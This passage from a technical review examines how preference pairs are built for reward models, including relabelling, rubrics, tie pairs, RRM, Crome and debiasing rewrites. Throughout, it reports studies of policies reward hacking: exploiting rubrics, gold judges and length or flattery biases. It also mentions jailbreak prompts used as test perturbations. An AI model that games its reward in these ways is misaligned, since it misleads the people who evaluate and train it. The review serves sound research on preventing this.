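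Their comparison of four public datasets supports the same conclusion. Accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.6 with connectivity and 0.2 with the average margin. These figures are uncertain because the two least accurate datasets differ by only 0.8 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Still, SHP came second in accuracy despite its narrow margins, which suggests that a dataset of closer pairs can beat one of clearer pairs if its comparisons are more relevant to the test.

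### Telling a useful hard pair from a mislabelled one

A reward model's loss cannot separate mislabelled pairs from misleading ones, so a developer needs evidence from outside the model. One workable procedure combines several of the checks above:

1. Split the data into parts and score each part with several reward models trained only on the others. A model that has already trained on a wrong label may have memorised it, which would hide the error.
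2. Set aside the pairs with an average margin near zero or below it, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many wrong labels the scores miss.
3. Get fresh judgements on these pairs without showing the original label, and show the two responses in both orders. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 12 verdicts on each of 512 pairs. If each verdict were a coin toss, at least 10 of the 12 would agree only about 4% of the time, so that level of agreement suggests a real preference.
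4. Have people, or a judge from a different model family, check a sample of the pairs on which the verdicts agree. Twelve verdicts from one judge repeat its biases twelve times. Ask for a specific reason, such as a false statement or a missed instruction, and verify it where possible.
5. If the verdicts support the original label and the reason holds up, keep the pair, even if every reward model orders it the wrong way. If they clearly contradict the label, reverse it or drop the pair. If they are split, use the proportion as a soft label or leave the pair out.
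6. Train one reward model with the confirmed hard pairs and another with the same number of ordinary pairs in their place. Compare them by best-of-N selection and, if possible, by training a policy, with a separate measure of quality in both cases.

Relabelling is most of the work. If a fifth of 100,000 pairs are doubtful, getting 12 verdicts on each takes 240,000 verdicts. Starting with four and asking for more only when they disagree would take fewer. But if each verdict on a close pair is effectively a coin toss, all four will agree one time in eight, so more close pairs would pass as clear ones.

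## Choosing which part of the quality range to cover

Even a correctly labelled pair teaches a reward model about only one part of the quality range, such as how to tell bad responses from worse ones or good responses from excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the strong end matters far more, because over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model's errors on the best responses. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which studies video generators, recommends something close to the opposite, teaching the reward model to treat all good responses as equal.

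### Why errors at the top cost more

The argument starts from the same exponential weighting as DPO, in which the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the proxy reward $r$ runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength $\lambda$ is 0.01, the multiplier for a response that scores 0.99 is about 8,100 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.90. The policy almost stops producing low-scoring responses, so their exact order hardly matters.

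Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem with two assumptions. First, for each prompt, the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, so a gold reward of 0.9 means that a response beats 90% of what the starting policy writes. Second, the proxy reward is a function $f$ of the gold reward and is also uniform, so the proxy can put responses in the wrong order but cannot change the spread of scores. With $k = 1/\lambda$, the optimal policy's KL divergence is

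$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(k-1)e^{k}+1}{e^{k}-1} + \log k - \log(e^{k}-1),$$

whatever $f$ is. Its average gold reward, which is also its win rate against the starting policy, is

$$W = \frac{k}{e^{k}-1}\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{ku}\,du,$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true quality of the responses that score $u$.

At $k=100$, a proxy that reverses the order of the top 10% of responses lowers the win rate more than one that reverses the bottom 10%. The optimal policy's average proxy score is about 0.99. With the top 10% reversed, a response with score $u$ in that range has true quality $1.9-u$, so the win rate is about 0.91. Reversing the bottom 10% has no visible effect, because the policy gives those responses a total probability of about $e^{-90}$. The last column of the table covers a proxy that orders only the top 10% correctly and reverses everything else.

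| $k$ | KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Bottom 10% reversed | Top 10% reversed | Only top 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 96.7% | 96.7% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 99.9% |

The two proxies that reverse one tenth both order 99% of random pairs correctly, so we can't use held-out accuracy to distinguish them. The proxy in the last column orders only 19% of random pairs correctly, but it performs as well as a perfect proxy with enough optimisation.

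With the top 10% reversed, the win rate rises and then falls, as in over-optimisation. But it never falls below 90%, so this kind of error can't explain a policy that ends up writing gibberish. That requires some bad responses to get top scores. The theorem covers this case poorly because its proxy depends only on true quality. Such a proxy must give equally good responses equal scores, so it can't overrate only the bad responses that contain a certain phrase.

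*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of such an error. Two ordinary responses each have a starting probability of 49%, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. A third has a starting probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4, but the highest proxy score, 0.64. Under the exponential weighting, average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at $k=30$, then falls to 0.43 at $k=300$.

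The formula for $W$ still works here if we replace $f^{-1}(u)$ with the average quality of all responses that score $u$, the quantity Gui and colleagues used for best-of-N. In that form, it supports using some preference pairs to keep bad responses from getting top scores and others to rank excellent responses above good ones. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the second use.

Real training also stops well short of the exact optimum. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses how policy-gradient methods such as PPO move towards it in a simplified setting with one prompt. An update raises a response's probability according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average and how likely the response already is. Errors on below-average responses therefore do little harm, which supports the argument about the top of the quality range. But errors on responses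 that the policy almost never produces also have little effect for a long time, so accuracy about excellent responses matters less until the policy starts to produce them.

Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models against 13 reward models each. A reward model's accuracy usually better predicted how much the policy improved when they ignored errors in which the rejected response scored below the policy's average. Even so, the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

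### The trouble with borrowed excellence

Excellent responses are rare in a policy's own samples. Finding two from its top 1% takes about 200 samples and a judge that can recognise them. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, favouring top-scoring responses also lowered reward-model accuracy. A stronger model can write excellent responses, but the reward model may then learn to reward the stronger model's style.

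Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical questions. They sampled one set of answer pairs from their starting policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had GPT-4.1 label both. They trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models on each set, then trained the policy against each reward model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians.

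| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| From Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Using the stronger model's responses alone made the policy worse. Adding them to the policy's own responses raised the win rate but not the benchmark score. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the reward model learned superficial features that GPT-4.1 rates highly. The test used only about 5,000 prompts. Its reward model also started from Llama 3.1 8B while the policy started from Qwen, a mismatch that Malik and colleagues found harmful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that much larger off-policy datasets have produced good reward models.

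### Turning a difference into a written criterion

Their alternative is to use strong responses to write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model checks a response against the list, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it meets. A criterion such as "mentions that urgent imaging is needed" does not depend on who wrote the answer, so a stronger model's style should have less influence on the reward. The procedure has four steps:

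1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores a pool of strong responses with that rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the two highest-scoring responses and revises the rubric so that it separates them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the revised rubric.

In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identify a blood clot behind the eye as an emergency, and each scores 18 out of 20, but only one calls for an urgent scan. GPT-4.1 adds the urgent scan as a criterion and makes a few other changes, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

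GPT-4.1 is given no label for either response, so it has to judge which differences matter. Other methods start from labelled pairs. *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) describe generating criteria that explain why one response was chosen over another, then keeping a rubric only if a model that applies it picks the same response. This check filters out criteria that favour the rejected response, but it also passes a criterion that rewards length if the chosen response is longer. *QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts a teacher model's response with a weaker one from the policy, which should produce criteria for what the policy still lacks, not for separating two excellent answers.

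Zhang and colleagues compared several pools of responses. The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. They trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The table shows win rates against Qwen3-8B, as judged by GPT-4.1.

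| Training method | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

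Better pairs produced better policies in all three areas. Diversity added three points in health and at most one in the other two. On general prompts, imitating Gemini beat the unrefined rubric, and the best rubric beat imitation by only 3.8 points.

The refined rubrics also agreed with GPT-4.1 more often about pairs of strong responses, with agreement rising from 40.3% for the first rubric to 49.2% after refinement with four great pairs and 47.9% with four diverse pairs. These figures count ties as errors, so part of the improvement may come from longer rubrics producing fewer ties. The diverse pairs led to the best policies even though the great pairs led to more accurate rubrics for strong responses, so that accuracy can't fully explain the better policies.

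Longer training runs in health and finance provide the most direct evidence on reward hacking. Win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly with the first rubric or one refined with a single pair. They declined only late in training with rubrics refined with four diverse pairs, so using four pairs delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it.

### When the same model writes the rubric and judges the result

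Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge win rates, so that disagreement between two models would not affect the comparison between pools. Part of each gain may therefore come from the policy learning GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmarks are a partial check on this, because experts wrote their criteria. The best rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351 and the score on a finance benchmark from 0.269 to 0.302. But both benchmarks also use rubrics, and may miss the same problems as GPT-4.1's rubrics.

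*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested for such blind spots on medical questions, with a different set of rubrics. Three leading models from different companies compared the trained policy with its starting point. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the starting policy on 78.4% when the rubric was withheld. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

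Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because a rubric can list what an answer should contain, but not every way it can go wrong. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something. Comparing excellent responses could make this imbalance worse, because they have few obvious faults and often differ in what they mention. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes to their medical rubrics, 56.5% of the new penalties and prohibitions came from good pairs and 43.5% from great ones.

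Emphasising the criteria that separate the policy's current responses does not always help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a separate gold judge. The gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell, averaging 28.2% late in training, while the training score kept rising. Giving more weight to the criteria on which the policy's responses differed most lowered that average to 27.0%, while ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step raised it to 30.1%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra weight fell on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

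The pairs can also come from the policy itself. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier version and add criteria to the rubrics during training. On general prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the win rate was 68.2%, compared with 62.2% for human-written rubrics alone. Extracting criteria from single responses gave 64.9%, so comparing two responses accounted for part of the gain. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of that gain probably came from longer answers.

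Using a separate judge is safer than using one model for both jobs, but a policy can learn to exploit both models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, describes a policy that also exploited the gold judge and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Giving good responses the same score

Lian and colleagues start from a limitation of the Bradley–Terry loss. Their annotators mark each video as passing or failing on a single quality, such as whether bodies are free of deformities. Pairing passing videos with failing ones teaches the reward model to score every pass above every fail, but doesn't constrain how it scores passing videos relative to one another. If some passing videos share a spurious feature, the model can score them far above the rest.

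Suppose two equally good videos score 6 and 2, and a failing one scores −2. Their margins over the failing video are 8 and 4, which give gradient weights of 0.0003 and 0.02, so training on ordinary pairs like these barely changes the gap between the good videos. Under the exponential weighting with $\lambda=1$, the policy would favour the first good video over the second by a factor of 55. The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* excludes this case because it assumes that proxy scores are uniform.

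To close the gap, Lian and colleagues add tie pairs made of two passing videos, even from unrelated prompts, with the loss

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m).$$

The derivative of the loss on a tie pair with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$. It is zero when the two scores are equal and 0.48 at a margin of 4, so training on a tie pair pulls the scores together most strongly when they are furthest apart.

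GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage sets the direction and size of the update. Suppose a group of eight videos has one good video that scores 6, five good ones that score 2 and two bad ones that score −2. The top video's advantage is 1.88, and each of the other good ones has an advantage of 0.21. If all six good videos score 2 and the bad ones still score −2, each good video has an advantage of 0.58, and the policy learns from what the good videos have in common.

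Lian and colleagues trained reward models on 350,000 pass–fail pairs, with and without 150,000 tie pairs, and used these models to train the video generator HunyuanVideo. Two automatic measures, separate from the reward models, scored the realism of people and the quality of motion.

| Reward model's training pairs | Accuracy | Realism of people | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
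| Pass over fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Also ties between passing videos | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| Also ties between failing videos | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |

Ties between passing videos hardly changed accuracy but clearly improved the generator. They also raised realism from 0.867 to 0.886 with a different reward-model design. These results come from full reinforcement learning, but they compare only finished generators and don't show how quality changed during optimisation.

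Adding ties between failing videos removed most of the benefit. Lian and colleagues explain that two failures can differ greatly in severity, so calling them equal adds false labels. That experiment also used a different loss, the Bradley–Terry model with ties, so the extra pairs may not be the only cause. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proposes this model for reward learning, and *Reward Lightning* (2026) applies it to video. In the model's usual form, the probability that the first response wins is $\sigma(m-\log k)$, where $k>1$ now sets how common ties are. With $k=5$, two responses with equal scores tie two thirds of the time.

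Flattening can also go too far. When Lian and colleagues added a second loss that pushed every video towards a plain pass or fail, accuracy stayed at about 78%, but realism fell from 0.900 to 0.883 and motion quality from 0.33 to 0.12. They blame the average margin between passing and failing videos, which shrank by a fifth. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all scores equally would change nothing. More likely, the extra loss removed useful differences between videos.

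### When to separate good responses and when to tie them

The choice depends on whether the good responses differ in quality. Lian and colleagues propose asking, for each criterion being scored, whether two passing responses are equally good or nearly so. Two videos without deformed hands are equal in that respect, so they can form a tie pair. Two medical answers with the right diagnosis may still differ in ways that matter to a patient, and labeling them a tie would train the reward model to ignore those differences.

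The judge must also be able to tell the best responses apart. Suppose optimisation has confined the policy to responses that the proxy ranks in the top 10%. If the proxy orders them correctly, further optimisation pushes the win rate towards 100%. The win rate settles at 95% if the proxy ties them and falls to 90% if the proxy reverses their order. Training the proxy to separate them helps only if the judge orders them better than chance, which a developer can check by collecting repeated blind verdicts on pairs of top-scoring responses. If the judge is guessing, the win rate would also be about 95% at first, but if some spurious feature decides the guesses, the policy will exaggerate that feature as training continues.

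A reward can combine both approaches by letting responses tie on qualities that are either present or absent and separating them on the rest. The balance may also need to change during training. Once every response in a GRPO group passes, the scores are nearly equal, and dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the small differences that remain. A group whose scores span 0.1 then produces advantages as large as one whose scores span 10. The developer then needs either finer distinctions that a judge can confirm or a rule that skips groups whose responses don't really differ in quality.

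## Building pairs that separate quality from length, format and flattery

A tie pair is useful when a developer knows that two responses are equally good. More often, one is better but also differs in ways that should not count. Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The chosen response is "**Boil it for 10 minutes**, then cool it in iced water so that it stops cooking and peels easily." The rejected response is "About 5 minutes." The label is right because the yolk is still runny after five minutes. But the chosen response is also longer and has bold text, so the label is as consistent with rewarding long answers as with rewarding correct times.

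More pairs of the same kind may not teach a reward model to score quality rather than a feature that correlates with it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the chosen responses in a dataset are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. In the extreme case, the feature is exactly proportional to quality. Let the score be $b_q q + b_a a$, where $q$ is quality and $a$ is the spurious feature. If $a = cq$ for every response, the score equals $(b_q + c\,b_a)\,q$, so the labels determine only the sum $b_q + c\,b_a$ and not the individual weights, however many pairs are collected.

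Real correlations are weaker, so the weights can be separated with enough examples. In a linear regression, if two features have a correlation of 0.9, estimating either weight takes about five times as many examples as it would if they were uncorrelated. But if annotators favour long answers, collecting more labels won't remove that bias. The alternative is to build pairs that break the correlation.

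### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, short for robust reward model, needs no new responses and no new judgements. Liu and colleagues shuffle the dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with the responses to two other prompts. That makes six responses, two of the prompt's own and four borrowed, which can form 15 pairs. Three rules label them:

1. If both responses belong to the prompt, keep the original label.
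2. If only one belongs to the prompt, that one is chosen.
3. If neither does, the pair is a tie.

The first rule covers only the original pair. The second covers eight pairs and the third covers six, so each original pair yields 14 new ones. Suppose one of the other prompts asks for the capital of Australia. Its chosen response is "**Canberra**. It has been the seat of parliament since 1927, although many people guess Sydney", and its rejected response is "Sydney." Some of the pairs for the egg prompt are then:

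| First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "**Boil it for 10 minutes**, then cool it…" | "About 5 minutes." | First is better |
| "About 5 minutes." | "**Canberra**. It has been the seat…" | First is better |
| "**Boil it for 10 minutes**, then cool it…" | "Sydney." | First is better |
| "**Canberra**. It has been the seat…" | "Sydney." | Tie |

In the second row, a short, plain, wrong answer ranks above a long response with bold text because it at least answers the question.

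The rules rest on a causal model in which Liu and colleagues assume that a label can depend on how well each response serves the prompt, and on artefacts such as length, formatting or a stock opening, which don't depend on the prompt. Changing the prompt while keeping the responses fixed separates these two influences. The Canberra answer beats "Sydney" when the question is about Australia and ties with it when the question is about eggs. Both responses stay the same length, so length cannot explain why the label changed.

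The borrowed pairs also weaken the correlation between length and winning. Each response is borrowed as often as it appears under its own prompt, so the longer response wins half of the pairs that the second rule labels. If the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs, it wins (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, of all the pairs that have a winner.

Most borrowed responses are so easy to reject that a reward model learns almost nothing from them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 original pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label, with a tie counting as 0.5. This rule keeps pairs that the model gets wrong or gets right with no more than 80% confidence. They kept about 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs. In the final dataset, the chosen responses were shorter on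 average than the rejected ones, probably because a model that favors longer responses fails most often when the borrowed response is the longer one.

### What the borrowed pairs achieved

Both reward models started from Gemma 2 9B and took two responses at a time as input. Liu and colleagues tested them on RewardBench and used them to pick responses to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. They also used each model to label the best and worst of five responses as a pair for DPO. The win rates are against GPT-4's answers.

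| Test | Ordinary reward model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-8, length-corrected win rate | 36.9% | 47.7% |
| Best-of-64, length-corrected win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |
| Best-of-64, uncorrected win rate | 57.6% | 63.0% |
| Best-of-64, average characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |
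| DPO policy, length-corrected win rate | 33.5% | 52.5% |

Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised RRM's corrected win rate by 15 points and the ordinary model's by less than 4, so RRM held up better under stronger selection. The uncorrected win rate rose much less, from 57.6% to 63.0%. Much of the corrected gain therefore comes from winning about as often with answers 40% shorter.

Liu and colleagues suspect that reasoning got worse because artefacts matter less in mathematics and code. The second rule may also have contributed, since it rewards a wrong solution just for addressing the right problem. Removing the ties made little difference. The DPO policy's corrected win rate was then 51.7%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. None of these experiments used full reinforcement learning.

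Liu and colleagues also tested a planted artefact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses and retraining both reward models. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each test prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and counted how often the top-scoring response had it. With 64 samples and a 5% rate, at least one sample has the phrase for 96% of prompts. A reward model that always scores responses with the phrase highest would therefore pick one 96% of the time, and a model whose scores are unaffected by the phrase would do so 5% of the time. The top-scoring response had the phrase less often with RRM than with the ordinary model, and the same was true of a planted emoji.

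A likely explanation is that the borrowed pairs make the phrase a weaker predictor of which response was chosen. In the original pairs, the phrase appears only in chosen responses. After the borrowed pairs are added, but before any filtering, the chosen response has the phrase in about 56% of the pairs where only one response contains it. A random phrase is easier to separate from quality than length is, because the phrase is unrelated to quality, while longer answers are often better.

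The borrowed pairs also fail to rule out a bias toward length. A reward model could give 0 to every off-topic response and 10 to every on-topic one, plus a bonus for length if the response is on-topic. It would get every pair under the second rule right and score every pair under the third rule as a tie, yet still rank on-topic responses by length alone. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the new pairs removes the influence of artefacts, but this model fits all of those pairs perfectly. In practice, it may be easier for training to reduce a network's reliance on length everywhere than to produce a bonus that applies only on topic, which would explain why the responses RRM picked were shorter.

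Taking the rejected response from a similar prompt would make the pairs harder, because the reward model could not reject it by its topic. Park and colleagues make their off-topic pairs this way, by having GPT-4 answer a slightly different instruction. But such a response may also answer the original prompt well, so somebody has to check the label.

### Rewriting one quality at a time

To rule out a length bonus for on-topic responses, the data need pairs in which both responses are on topic and quality differs for a known reason. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) build such pairs in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, called Crome, has four steps:

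1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity.
2. It rewrites the rejected response to improve one quality at a time, and the chosen response to worsen one quality at a time. Each rewrite forms a pair with the response it came from.
3. Some pairs, both original and rewritten, also appear under an unrelated prompt, where they count as ties.
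4. An ordinary reward model filters the new pairs with the same 0.2 threshold as in RRM.

In the egg example, improving the accuracy of the rejected response gives "About 10 minutes", which beats "About 5 minutes". Making the chosen response less accurate gives "**Boil it for 5 minutes**, then cool it in iced water…", which loses to the original. Counting words does not show which response is better in either pair. When the question is the one about Australia, "About 10 minutes" and "About 5 minutes" tie.

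Training on pairs of equal length raises the reward model's weight on accuracy but doesn't directly change its weight on length, because length cancels out of the margin. The ties are meant to change that weight directly. They include rewritten pairs because a more accurate rewrite may also be longer, and training on the tie then teaches the reward model to give no reward for the extra length alone.

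The starting data were about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the final set was about 3.5 times as large. In a later version of the paper, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) added DPO training. The table compares three reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that take two responses at a time. reWordBench consists of RewardBench pairs with changes that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases, typos and stray punctuation.

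| Test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, right answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5% | 67.7% | 83.2% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| RewardBench 2, average | 58.0% | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 63.9% | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8% | 37.5% | 31.9% |
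| DPO policy, length-corrected win rate | 52.4% | 56.2% | 59.9% |

The third row is consistent with the loophole in RRM. When both answers are on topic and the right one is much shorter, RRM improves on the ordinary model by only four points, while Crome improves on it by nearly 20. A reward model that simply gave short answers higher scores would also do well on these cases. A preference for short answers is unlikely to fully explain Crome's gain, though, because the policy trained with Crome's labels wrote answers almost as long as those from the policy trained with the ordinary model's labels.

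RRM also did not shorten answers here. Its DPO policy's answers were 6% longer than those from the ordinary model's policy, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments they were 29% shorter. The two studies used different training data, so RRM's effect on length may depend on the pairs it starts from.

Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench shrinks to two points when the reward models score one response at a time, as PPO requires. In that setting, RRM scores higher than Crome on Chat Hard, 69.2% to 65.8%.

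### What Crome's ablations and robustness tests add

Most of Crome's improvement comes from the rewrites. With rewrites and no ties, it beat RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench, and adding ties under unrelated prompts raised the margin to 5.4. Ties between a response and its paraphrase added nothing on RewardBench, though they may seem more natural. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing can accidentally change the substance, and that paraphrases don't vary in the ways real responses do. When they rewrote fixed surface features, such as emoji, length and formatting, instead of the qualities Gemini listed, accuracy on RewardBench fell.

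The reward model probably does more than reproduce Gemini's judgments, because it was 2.9 points more accurate on RewardBench than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The choice of rewriter still matters. With the smaller Gemma 3 27B in Gemini's place, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 73.1% to 67.9% on reWordBench, which was still above RRM.

On reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, by an average of 9.1 points. But the average lead would be about 4 points without the four kinds that add a jailbreak prompt (text designed to get a model to ignore its safety training). Crome led by between 28 and 51 points on three of these and by about 2 points on the fourth. On another kind of change, which appends the losing program to the winning one and vice versa, Crome did 31 points worse than RRM.

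Best-of-N selection gave mixed evidence. With 32 samples per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest ties. A test with harmful requests is less reassuring:

| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | Best of 2 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 32.8% | 42.1% |
| RRM | 32.5% | 41.7% |
| Crome | 32.2% | 39.4% |

Selecting harder against any of the three made the answers less safe, and Crome only slowed the decline. Srivastava and colleagues present the result as a success because Crome's figures are the lowest. The 2025 version tests policies only by best-of-N selection. The main experiments of the 2026 version add DPO but no reinforcement learning, so they do not show how a policy would affect Crome's scores over a long training run.

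### Adding the unwanted feature to the rejected response

A developer who already knows which feature causes trouble can build pairs more directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reward models favour length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o rewrote a response to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it, and the two rewrites formed a test pair. Both responses therefore carry GPT-4o's habits, so a reward model's preference for those habits should largely cancel out.

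The test used 100 such pairs for each feature, with three human judgements on each pair. Four reward models trained on the Skywork-Reward pairs chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

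The training data slightly favour some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Even a small bias in the data can produce a consistent preference in the reward model. If a reward model could distinguish responses only by whether they were lists, its loss would be lowest when it scored lists higher by log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Even this modest margin makes a list outscore any response that is otherwise equal, so best-of-N selection picks a list whenever one is available among equally good answers.

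To correct a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues take these steps:

1. Label the responses in the training pairs for the feature.
2. Select pairs in which neither response has it.
3. Have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response.
4. Pair the result with the original chosen response, which stays chosen.
5. Fine-tune the existing reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs.

With flattery added, the rejected egg answer might become "What a thoughtful question! You clearly care about getting this right. About 5 minutes." The answer with the correct time is still better. The pair needs no new judgement as long as the added feature does not make the rejected response better than the chosen one.

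The next table shows how retraining changed the reward models' behaviour, in percentage points. Disagreement is the share of test pairs on which the model's choice differed from that of most annotators.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
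| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The reward models' preference for every feature fell, but their agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Agreement may have worsened for lists and flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to over-correction, since the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Average RewardBench scores hardly changed. Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness reduced all three biases but lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9 points. The study did not train a policy or test best-of-N selection.

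This method risks over-correction. The feature appears only in the rejected responses of the new pairs, so they train the reward model to penalize it rather than ignore it. Mixing the new pairs with original ones would allow some control. Out of 100 original pairs in which just one response is a list, the list is preferred in about 65 and rejected in about 35. Adding 31 pairs in which the list is rejected makes the two counts roughly equal, and adding more makes a list a sign of a bad answer. For jargon, about nine new pairs per 100 would be enough. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned mostly on new pairs, adding a few hundred ordinary ones for lists and jargon.

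### Changing the training instead of the pairs

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewrites to decide how much each original pair should count. They apply fixed editing rules to the chosen response, such as removing bold text and headings, deleting repeated sentences or toning down confident wording. If removing the style changes the margin a lot, the reward model was relying on style, and the pair gets a smaller weight in the loss. With $m$ as the original margin and $m'$ as the margin after an edit, the weight is

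$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s), \qquad s = \text{average of } |m-m'| \;+\; \mu \times \text{share of edits with } m' < 0,$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of an extra penalty. Suppose that removing the bold from the egg answer lowers its margin from 2.0 to 1.6. The pair then counts for 0.6 of its usual weight. If the margin falls to 0.5, the pair counts for only 0.1. The weights change throughout training as the model changes.

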